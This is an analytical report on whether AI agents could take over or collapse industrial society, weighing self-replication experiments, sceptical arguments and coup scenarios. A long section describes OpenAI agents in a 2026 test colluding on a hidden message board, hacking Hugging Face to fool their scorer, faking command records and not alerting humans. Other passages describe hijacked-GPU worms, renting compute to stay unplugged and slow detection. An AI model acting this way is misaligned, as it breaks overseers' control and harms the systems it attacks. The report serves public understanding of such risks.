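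One argument is that an attacker needs only one overlooked flaw, while defenders have to fix them all. That explains how an attacker gets into one utility, but crippling a country means getting into a great many at once and doing serious damage in each.

Shared software makes this easier. Thousands of organisations use the same operating systems, security products and cloud companies, so a single flaw can expose all of them. That is why the faulty update of 2024 spread so far. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel thinks agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. It also describes a worm that researchers at the company Calif built with help from AI models. The worm could take over accounts on the Chinese messaging app WeChat and spread to a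 user's contacts without anyone clicking anything.

Concentration also helps defenders, because a large provider can send one fix to all its customers and can afford a better security team than a rural water company. The software that runs pumps and breakers also varies much more from one utility to another than office software does. A flaw in a common product could therefore give an attacker access to many utilities without control of their equipment.

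Hendrycks and colleagues list a cyber-weapon that could destroy a whole country's infrastructure "suddenly and comprehensively" among the possible superweapons that AI breakthroughs might bring, but they don't claim that present systems could do this. They think one person could cause a loss of control by releasing a capable agent without safeguards. Such an agent might fund itself by theft, as North Korea's hackers do, and copy itself to scattered data centres. In the simple path to catastrophe they sketch, the agent kills people with biological weapons and hijacked robots. The sketch doesn't include a blackout, which suggests that they don't think one would be sufficient on its own.

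### Amodei's warning

In June 2026 Amodei wrote that models like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had created the potential to disrupt finance and critical infrastructure. The essay of 12 September went further and gave dates. Its main evidence was the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei says the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. He thinks an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have caused catastrophic damage.

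His much-quoted worry about a takeover of the internet in 6 to 12 months, which means between mid-March and mid-September 2027, follows from this. Amodei gives no probability, and his sentence is about what a misaligned swarm could do if one existed, although Sabin calls it a prediction. He would therefore not be proved wrong if no such attack happened by September 2027. A fairer test would be whether agents can by then break into and keep control of very large numbers of ordinary, defended computers.

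Amodei put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars (Ortutay reports only "billions") and thought it would keep growing if AI became more powerful without guardrails. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so $500 billion would be less than half of one per cent of annual output. Damage on that scale would make the attack one of the most expensive cyberattacks in history, but it would not come close to ending industrial society. Amodei doesn't mention power stations or water in the passage. A hijacked internet would harm both, but a utility whose pumps can run without the internet would keep supplying water.

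Security specialists disagreed about the warning. Numa Dhamani of the company iVerify told Sabin that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible, because it consists of so many different networks and technologies, and asked what "take over" would mean. It could mean hijacking a large share of the world's computers, making the network unusable, or controlling what passes through it. The last of these is far harder than the others. Sabin also points out that the agents in the July incident were taking a hacking test with their safety filters turned off. That weakens the incident as evidence about the products OpenAI sells, but less so as evidence about models that anyone can download, because users can remove the safety training from those.

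### Living on other people's computers

Dubber and Lazar's weapon and Amodei's botnet would both have to survive outside their makers' computers. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute explained to Ortutay how an agent might do this. It could contact a company that rents out computing power and move to hardware that its developer doesn't control. Nobody would turn it off, because it would pay its own bills or because whoever was paying wouldn't know it was there. It could then spread by hacking more machines or finding money, for instance in Bitcoin.

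John Thickstun called this "completely unrealistic" because today's best models need massive data centres. He told Ortutay that he would take the fear more seriously if there were even theoretical evidence that a model could replicate itself on other systems.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) had already reported practical evidence in May, more than four months earlier. The researchers, from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous abilities in AI, told each model to break into a server, copy an AI model and its supporting software there, and start the copy running. A run counted as a success if the copy answered questions. The open-weight models, which anyone can download, copied themselves. Claude and GPT have no access to their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so they installed a copy of the larger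 Qwen model instead.

| Model doing the hacking | Model it installed | Chips for one copy | Rent per hour | Success, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | Two H100s | $5–8 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | Two H100s | $5–8 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | Two H100s | $5–8 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | Two H100s | $5–8 | 19% |
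| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | One A100 | $1–2 | 33% |

In a further test, Air and colleagues gave a single instruction to the smallest of these models, running on a machine in Canada. It broke into a server in the United States and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. Each server had a different weakness, and the whole process took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help.

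So Thickstun is wrong about modest models, which need one or two chips that anyone can rent. He is closer to the truth about the strongest models, though he still exaggerates. Companies need massive data centres to serve millions of customers, but running one copy takes far less hardware. The larger Qwen model's weights fill about 119 gigabytes. A model ten times that size would need about fifteen 80-gigabyte chips for its weights, and some more for working memory. Those chips would fit in a few expensive servers, which a university or a medium-sized company might own.

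The harder problem for a frontier model trying to escape is obtaining its own weights, which its developer guards. If it instead works through the developer's paid service, the developer can cut it off. It could also hand the job to a weaker open model, as Claude and GPT did in the experiment. Aguirre's point that nobody could unplug the agent therefore applies best to open models, which don't need to escape because copies are already widespread.

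A lack of money probably wouldn't stop such agents. METR estimated in 2024, in a threat model that Longterm Wiki reproduces, that agents with 5% of the market in one common type of email fraud would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At Air and colleagues' prices, $200 million would rent enough hardware to run roughly 3,000 to 4,500 copies of the larger Qwen model, or up to about 23,000 of the smaller one, continuously for a year. That would be large for a criminal gang, but tiny compared with the millions of copies that a leading AI company could run for its customers or for defence. Renting would also leave accounts and payments that investigators could trace.

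Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, thinks these costs give defenders an advantage they have never had against botnets. He told Sabin that an ordinary botnet runs on hijacked devices almost for free, while an AI swarm needs a model and computing power. A commercial model's owner can watch it and switch it off, and an attacker who uses an open model still has to pay for the computing. Lee calls this "a clear leash". Anthropic has already seen some criminals try to escape the owner's oversight by moving to open models after running into Claude's safeguards.

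Guan and colleagues' worm also got around the other half of Lee and Thickstun's argument. It ran its model on the GPUs of machines it had taken over, so each new infection cost the attacker nothing. Infected machines without a suitable chip, including small internet-connected devices, sent their model queries to a machine that had one. A worm of this design needs only some victims with GPUs and can use the rest to reach further targets. This is a serious answer to Lee and Thickstun, although the researchers tested the worm on a network they had built to be vulnerable.

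Finding targets outside the laboratory would be harder. Air and colleagues told their agents where the target was, gave each target a single easy flaw and left out the usual defences. They think the main obstacle in the real world would be finding servers with good enough GPUs that an agent could both reach and break into. Palisade's public simulator assumes an unlimited supply of such servers and shows Opus 4.6 producing 13,000 copies in twelve hours, The Decoder reports. Another twelve hours at the same growth rate would give about 170 million copies, probably more than all the world's AI chips could run. The simulator shows how quickly the supply of targets would become the limit, but not how large that supply is. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has warned that the smaller companies renting out GPUs have weak security, according to MindStudio, which would make them obvious targets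 for an agent.

Detection is another obstacle, but it may be a weaker one. Defenders might notice a model being copied, since that means moving a hundred gigabytes or so, but Dubber and Lazar say thieves have repeatedly taken hundreds of gigabytes from large organisations before anyone noticed. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes in tests by Air and colleagues, who cite a median of 10 days for a company to detect an intruder. Guan and colleagues' worm was slower, taking about five days to reach half of its small network, which would give an alert security team time to act. Neither group tested the self-repairing network of scattered pieces that Dubber and Lazar describe. Both put a whole model on one machine, so defenders who found a copy could kill it by wiping that machine.

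These experiments measured whether agents could spread when told to. Air and colleagues note that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, although success on the relevant tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists some of these tasks, including opening a cloud account, passing identity checks and taking model weights from a protected server.

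An agent might also stay inside the company that developed it, where it would have the best chips and wouldn't need to steal any weights. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. The developer could still shut these agents down once it noticed them.

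## The case that these scenarios are implausible or badly specified

Sceptics rarely deny that AI agents can break into computers and copy themselves, but they doubt that anyone has explained how this could lead to the defeat or collapse of a society. One group of sceptics tried to work out the missing steps.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In 2025 the research organisation RAND published a study by Vermeer and two colleagues of whether AI could cause human extinction. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change, and set aside whether it would try.

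The study found that nuclear war would not kill everyone, even if an AI could launch all of the 12,000 or more warheads that nine countries hold. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all, the warheads could not irradiate all the world's farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The study also concluded that AI could not cause the use of nuclear weapons "at present", because of strict safeguards. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports RAND's qualification that this could change if governments bring AI into the chain of decisions or if an AI gains unauthorised access.

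Pathogens worried the team more. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Even leaving only 5,000 survivors out of 8 billion people would require killing about 99.99994% of them. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill them too. The AI might no longer be running by then. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the study's judgement that the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. The team could neither show that this scenario was likely nor rule it out.

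In the climate case, faster warming from carbon dioxide would not be enough to cause extinction, since people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make much more powerful greenhouse gases that last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world produces each year, could leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The study calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although the team could not see clearly what AI would contribute. An AI would have to organise production on that scale and hide it from international monitors.

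The study's results are mixed, although people often cite it as a refutation of AI doom. The team dismissed one case, left another undecided and found a possible counterexample in the last. They also noted that a real attacker might combine methods, so no single method would need to kill everyone. Their more solid finding is that extinction is hard to cause and very unlikely to happen by accident.

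Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people while staying hidden, and the ability to keep going without human maintainers. Vermeer thinks a system lacking any one of these would fail, but that somebody could plausibly build one with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

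The team excluded global catastrophes and societal collapse because they wanted to test the possibility of human extinction. Those other outcomes would require much less.

| RAND's requirement | For an AI takeover by force | For an unrecoverable collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of causing extinction | No, an aim that power would serve is enough | No, an accident or a human order could be enough |
| Control of physical systems | Yes | Yes |
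| Persuasion and concealment | Yes for a handover, less so in an open war | Mostly before the attack |
| Operating without people | Eventually | No |

An attacker that shut itself down along with the grid could not finish exterminating humanity, but it might still ruin an industrial society. RAND's work is therefore little evidence against the infrastructure scenario. It is more relevant to the armed scenario, in which the AI has to keep running after it wins.

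Vermeer is sceptical about extinction but still prepares for lesser disasters. He co-wrote *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a report on a RAND crisis exercise about a robot insurgency. The participants' priorities included more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan written before the crisis.

### Control first, killing later

Critics of the extinction study argue that the important threshold is the loss of human control, which an AI could bring about with far fewer deaths. Conquerors seldom kill all their subjects. In May 1940 the Dutch army surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the country's population of 9 million. The critics argue that an AI that gained control in a similar way could then take as long as it liked to do anything else, including killing everyone.

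The reply succeeds against anyone who treats the RAND study as reassurance about takeover, but it doesn't show that takeover is easy. The Dutch example leaves out that the surrender worked because German troops were already in the country and had been fighting there for days. The Blitz killed more than 40,000 British civilians, a share of the population several times as large as in the Dutch example, yet Britain fought on, largely because Germany could not land an army.

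The Dutch case helps the critics in another way. Dutch officials, railway workers and power station staff mostly kept working under the occupation, which shows that a conqueror can run a country with the labour of the people it defeated. An AI might do the same and put off self-sufficiency for years. But it could not kill those workers until it had replaced them, and in the meantime they could strike or sabotage its equipment. The AI would therefore still have to meet RAND's fourth requirement eventually.

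The critics also object that RAND examined only three methods, and that a system much cleverer than the researchers might think of another. This is a fair objection to the hypothesis as worded, which covers every scenario anyone could describe, but it is a poor reason to believe that a fourth method exists.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They class AI with electricity and the internet, and see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. The label "normal" is slightly misleading, because it doesn't mean mundane or predictable, as they explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025).

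Some skeptics expect the effects of AI to take decades, because inventing a method, building a product from it and getting people to change how they work are separate steps. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after the first central power station, until their owners redesigned them around production lines. Progress is slower where mistakes are dangerous. A program can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because they couldn't safely learn by trial and error on the road. If AI gains authority over dangerous equipment at that pace, people will probably see it fail in minor jobs before they trust it with major ones.

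Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power. They would rather stop a very capable system from acquiring power than concentrate on giving it the right aims. Writers who fear superintelligence tend to concentrate on aims because they assume that such a system will acquire power. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer methods that engineers already use, such as giving each program only the access its task requires, monitoring it, and fitting circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a safety limit. They don't want a person to approve every action, because the approver soon starts approving without checking.

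Narayanan and Kapoor answer Bostrom's paper clip story by arguing that a robot told to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible would be shut down and redesigned if it stole them or ignored traffic laws, long before anyone gave it control of a factory. This is a good answer to the worry about an AI that takes its orders too literally, but it is less convincing against an AI that behaves well until it has power. They accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem and expect advances in AI to improve detection too. Detection helps only if people act on what they find, which OpenBrain's committee fails to do in *AI 2027*.

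They also argue that a system's owner can use the same tools as an attacker to find flaws, and can look first and from the inside. Google, for example, has added language models to the tools it uses to test open-source software.

The essay has a large gap on the armed scenario because Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI, which they say involves classified capabilities and needs deeper analysis. The pressures they rely on elsewhere, such as lawsuits, revocable licences and the loss of customers to safer rivals, barely apply to armies. They point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, partly because an accident at a power station mainly hurts the country that owns it. Armed AI looks more like nuclear weapons than nuclear power. Armies may also be slow to adopt new technology, but that claim needs separate evidence.

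Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that further research could show this. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but later measurements showed that it would almost certainly miss. They contrast it with nuclear war, where more observation would not remove much of the uncertainty. The distinction is real, but it doesn't justify giving speculative risks less attention. If the later measurements had shown that the asteroid would hit, the time spent preparing would have been valuable. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects this use of the category, along with the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control is enough without alignment.

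### What changed in 2026

Slow adoption is a better argument about jobs than about attacks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan grant that an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to change its habits. Their confidence about misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and they name power grids among the systems that are poorly defended today. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, whose *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) asked whether AI is normal. Thompson shares their view of the labour market but is far more worried about the risks.

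Skeptics draw some comfort from the history of computer security. When the first worms spread across the internet, attackers gained a huge advantage for a while, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. Society responded with better browsers, automated testing and faster patches, without restricting access to computers. Programs that find software flaws at a scale no human could match have been free for years, and defenders have used them more than attackers have. But this precedent comes mainly from software that its makers can patch quickly. Utilities patch slowly, so they gain much less from learning about a flaw.

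The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a harder test for their view. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, published that September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit several mistakes. They had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is developing and testing a model, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity, because they underplayed how uneven its abilities are.

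The admission about testing weakens the original argument most, because slow adoption offers no protection against what agents do during testing. OpenAI's agents hacked a real company during an evaluation, before anybody had adopted them.

Kapoor and Narayanan still see the incidents mainly as a security failure. They say that known methods of AI control, which restrict and monitor what an agent can do whatever its aims, would have prevented the break-in, though more capable agents will need better methods. They think an extra dollar spent on control would probably achieve more than one spent on alignment, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They now consider it plausible that AI will shift the balance in cybersecurity towards attackers, and they call for urgent action. They also recommend investing in defences against other specific dangers, including military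 AI.

They also claim to have correctly predicted that dangerous behaviour would develop gradually, since the agents' misconduct became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. This evidence is subject to a selection effect, because agents that hid well would not be in the news. But if the ability to hide improves gradually, clumsy cases should come first, as they did. It is uncertain whether companies will fix the problem before agents become good at hiding it.

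### Science fiction that suits the laboratories

Other critics doubt the motives behind the warnings. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity company SentinelOne, told the Associated Press that the doomsday arguments are "sci-fi" and appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking". He thinks the leading laboratories are drawn to them because they help with recruitment. ABC News, which carried the story, reports a wider suspicion that the companies describe worst cases to make their work seem important.

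According to Kapoor and Narayanan, many security specialists largely blame the recent incidents on companies that neglected basic precautions, and don't think AI has reached a new milestone in hacking. In January 2026, participants in a Federation of American Scientists (2026) study of AI and cyber risk broadly agreed that the use of AI by attackers, including criminals and spies, had been "incremental, not transformative". Phishing, stolen passwords and known flaws still worked well enough. This described attackers' habits accurately at the time, but it came before Claude Mythos Preview and the July break-in. The same participants thought that AI's progress in reasoning and tool use was already widening what attackers could do.

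The laboratories do have an interest in warning that their products could end the world, because the warning advertises the products' power and strict rules might keep smaller rivals out. But they also have an interest in sounding safe, because fear drives customers away and leads governments to regulate. Coxon left a job at Anthropic to give his warning. Guerrero-Saade works for a company that sells protection against hackers and sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council. It is hard to say which way those ties would bias him, and the same is true of most people who know enough to have a view.

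A speaker's interest matters when listeners have to take the speaker's word. Amodei's guess about what a swarm could do in a year deserves less weight because he sells AI, and so does a colleague's p(doom). Interest matters much less for an experiment that outsiders can repeat, such as Guan and colleagues' test of whether a worm would spread through a network. Believers sometimes argue from motives too. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if they would, that isn't evidence that the essay is wrong.

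Some sceptics object to the vocabulary. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines and obscures more important issues. If the word suggests a rebellious personality, it distracts from the company that gave an agent too much access. But this objection doesn't show that the danger is any smaller, because an agent outside anyone's control could do the same damage whether or not it had anything like a will.

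### Stories as evidence

The most widely applicable objection is that details make a scenario more persuasive by making it easier to picture, even though each one is another thing that could be wrong. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group's estimate was about three times as high, although its event could not be more likely than the first group's.

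Readers can make the same mistake with *AI 2027* if they treat its vividness as a reason to think the scenario more likely. If a story has ten details and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole story has about an 11% chance. *AI 2027* has hundreds of details, down to the 6–4 vote of a committee.

Defenders of such stories answer that the exact committee vote, company and year don't matter, because each story stands for every sequence of events that ends the same way. They are right about the arithmetic, since a thousand mutually exclusive stories with a 0.01% chance each add up to 10%. An outcome can therefore be fairly likely even when each story about it is almost certainly wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument with their chess comparison, but people can be sure that Stockfish will win because it has already beaten humans in a great many games. There is no such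 record for AI systems against societies, so the total probability of the outcome has to be estimated from something other than the story.

Having many takeover stories also strengthens the case less if they all depend on the same step. Suppose that every version of the handover requires governments to give AI control of their weapons, and that the chance of this is 5%. Then the chance of a takeover by handover can't exceed 5%, however many stories there are. Readers can find the necessary steps in a scenario by removing its details one at a time and checking whether the ending still follows. The ending of *AI 2027* doesn't need the dates or the vote, but it does need the undetected misalignment of the final system and the surrender of the armed forces, so sceptics should focus on those two steps.

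Sceptics can also be unfair when they dismiss general warnings as too vague to assess and detailed scenarios as too detailed to be likely. Each complaint can be right about different pieces of writing, but together they leave the other side with nothing acceptable to write. Sceptics could fairly ask for a short list of the steps that every scenario needs, with a reason to believe each step and an observation that would count against it. Without such observations, anyone can excuse a failed prediction by saying that the scenario was only an example.

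## Who would start such an attack: an AI, a human commander or an accident

In either scenario, an AI might turn against people, a person might order the attack, or many AI systems might cause a disaster by reacting badly to one another. The origin affects what happens afterwards. A head of state has lawful access to an army, but an AI in a data centre does not. After an accident, nobody would be trying to stop the repair crews.

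### Power-seeking without malice

The usual argument is that an AI could attack people without hating them, because systems with very different goals would find many of the same things useful. Money, computing power and electricity help with almost any project, and a system can't finish its project if people switch it off. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and Bostrom later developed it under the name "instrumental convergence".

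A toy calculation shows why an AI would have reason to avoid shutdown under most goals. Suppose it can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its goal is a random ranking of the ten outcomes, shutdown comes top one time in ten. With 99 alternatives, it comes top one time in a hundred. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result of this type for environments with certain symmetries.

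To get from there to an attack on society, the argument needs five premises.

1. The AI has a goal that reaches beyond its current task, and it pursues that goal for a long time.
2. People would object to what it is doing and might try to stop or change it.
3. More resources and less interference would help it reach the goal.
4. It recognises this, and expects that force would work better than asking, bargaining or waiting.
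5. Nothing else it has learned, such as respect for the law, outweighs the gain.

The toy calculation supports only the third premise, which is the most secure of the five. The first premise is the weakest. The calculation assumed a random goal, but developers don't choose goals at random, and they mostly train AI on tasks that end. An agent whose only goal is to fix a program by Friday doesn't need a power station. People who accept the argument reply that companies want agents that can work for months with few instructions, and that training may give these agents broader aims than anyone requested. That may be true, but it is a prediction about training, and a general argument about the usefulness of resources can't establish it.

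### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

The Hugging Face break-in is the best real test of this argument so far, because hundreds of agents tried to get resources they had no right to. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use one particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string called a flag. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves.

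OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. On 8 July one agent concluded that its task was impossible and left a request for help where others could read it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed from about 1,300 transcripts. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, of the safety group METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of another safety group, Redwood Research, did this work during six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment from OpenAI, but it could remove confidential details from their account.

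OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 95% of the 700 attackers were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

The agents were only trying to cheat on a test. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They spent the next few days looking for a way to fool the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues think they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't make this check, so the agents could have passed without the attack by submitting the calculated flag.

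In its technical report, OpenAI instead says that the agents were trying to find the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and most had several. The AI classified 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 as wanting shared infrastructure or credentials. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 and solutions for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely. The two accounts differ mostly in emphasis, since both describe agents trying to get a better mark.

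The agents' coordination was much more impressive than their aim. One agent inherited a research file from another that had the same task and less time left. While active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Others acted as recruiters. The agents adopted words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid spoiling one another's work, and at least 19 published cryptographic keys so that others could check who had written a message. Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, which one agent called "permadeath". When the attack began, over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined in. However, some agents ignored requests to pause or blocked one another's work.

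These sacrifices are compatible with the instrumental argument for self-preservation, in which survival is useful only while it serves the goal. An agent that thought the scorer would fail it anyway had little reason to preserve itself. The argument explains less well why such an agent helped others with different tasks. OpenAI thinks the agents' habit of improvised collaboration came from training them to work in teams.

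The hunt for credentials supports the third premise. OpenAI describes agents that stopped thinking about their own tasks and gathered access because it might be useful to the group. The first premise has less support, since nothing suggests that any agent wanted something that would outlast the test. Still, some agents' aims had grown from passing one task to helping hundreds of strangers cheat, which nobody at OpenAI had asked for.

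### Cheating and hostility

The investigators found little sign of hostility to people. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained faked records in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The fakes they found were small tests of a way to deceive the scorer, and agents seldom discussed deceiving humans. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the intrusion, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". One agent asked the others whether it would be ethical to email a dataset's owner to request access. Another vetoed the email as manipulation, although the agents had already hacked the computer that the email account belonged to.

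Some agents refused to take part because they thought the attack was wrong. Far more noticed that the attack was outside their task but went ahead anyway. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found that only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

That combination is worrying even without hostility, because an indifferent agent can do a lot of damage as a by-product. But to destroy a society, agents would have to keep going while people were visibly dying. The investigation did not cover whether these agents would have done worse in other circumstances. It also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had misled them about an attack that its own copies took part in.

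The agents also did not escape in the way Aguirre fears. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers the whole time. OpenAI could therefore shut them down once it understood what was happening, but its security team did not begin to do so until 19 July, eleven days after that first request for help.

### Bad training and bad security

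Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and communicated because training had rewarded it. OpenAI's technical report confirms much of this. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Serious unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply over one training run.

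But "exactly" is too strong. OpenAI had taught its models to talk to one another through an official tool. Nobody planned for them to extend this to secret channels, but training then reinforced it. The agents in ExploitGym were also instructed to use only the specified flaw.

Misra's reading is closer to an explanation of how misalignment happens than to a reason not to worry about it, which is how sceptics sometimes present it. Developers reward what they can measure, and the system learns to pursue the measurement. Justin Cappos of New York University is gloomier. He says in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong* that models will use any available means unless somebody trains them otherwise, and that competition gives each company little reason to impose safety controls on its own.

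Other critics blame OpenAI's security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade called the hack an example of negligence. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, says basic engineering practices could have prevented it, and that talk of the models' intentions lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while advertising how powerful the models are. A guest on PBS News noted that one agent had described its actions as "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning, and that no system monitored the reasoning for such remarks.

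OpenAI's account largely supports the charge. In late May, a team there had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It now says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate after learning what to look for. It also found that the instructions and software from the public version of ChatGPT could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test.

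Negligence explains why nobody stopped the agents, but not why hundreds of them tried. Known precautions would probably have worked, which is some reason for hope, but OpenAI failed to take them despite having money, expertise and nearly two months of warnings. A plan for safe AI that depends on every laboratory always being careful needs to allow for such failures.

### A commander whose soldiers can't refuse

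In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow seized power and prepared to storm the Russian parliament. Officers of Alpha, an elite KGB unit, refused to lead the assault, and the coup collapsed within three days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could remove this kind of protection. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse, but if machines replaced these people, one person might command all the machines.

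This could happen without an obvious plot. In one of Forethought's examples, an army facing a dangerous rival hurries to replace soldiers with robots. The designers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but never specify which takes priority. If the head of state later gives an illegal order, some of the robots will carry it out. Forethought suggests that controlling part of the armed forces could be enough for a coup, because a few battalions have sometimes succeeded by preventing the rest from intervening.

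A hidden loyalty would be harder to guard against. The head of an AI company could order its AI staff to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models would build the same loyalty into their successors, until it reached military robots that had passed every security test. Researchers have already trained small-scale "sleeper agents", models that hide a behaviour until a particular signal appears. The head of the company might also keep the most capable models for himself and use them to plan a coup, design weapons or hack into the army's machines.

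There is a good case that this danger is nearer than a revolt by AI. It does not depend on the weakest premise of the instrumental argument, because a human supplies the ambition. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts from 1950 to 2010, about half of them successful, while no AI is known to have attempted one. A president or general also starts with lawful access to weapons. Solving alignment would not help by itself, since an AI that faithfully does what its commander wants would suit a commander who wants to seize power.

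"Nearer" here means that fewer things have to go wrong. It is not a claim about timing. Forethought says that all these risks depend on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and a robot army can't be loyal to anyone until a government has built it. Coups are also rare in established democracies. Forethought argues that AI would change this, but it has no actual case as evidence.

A successful coup would put a person in power, so it would not be an AI takeover, but it could become one. A ruler who had replaced every human ally with machines would have nobody left to check on the machines. Forethought expects that an AI that had only pretended to be loyal might eventually seize power for itself.

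Human commanders are a less likely cause of an unrecoverable collapse. A state that uses the cyber-weapons Dubber and Lazar describe for coercion wants its enemy to give in, so it needs an enemy government that still functions and a way to stop the attack. That restraint disappears if the state wants revenge or the commander loses control of the weapon.

### A disaster that nobody orders

*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, imagines a catastrophe in July 2028 that begins when a minor bug disables a company that manages traffic for many of the largest internet services. AI agents at those services automatically rent servers from other cloud companies, whose own agents mistake the rush for a cyberattack and lock out new customers. Businesses switch to servers on their own premises, and the extra electricity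 demand leads power companies' agents to impose rolling blackouts. Millions of driverless cars lose their connection and pull over, trapping ambulances in traffic. Meanwhile, small investors' trading agents chase the falling markets until the authorities close them.
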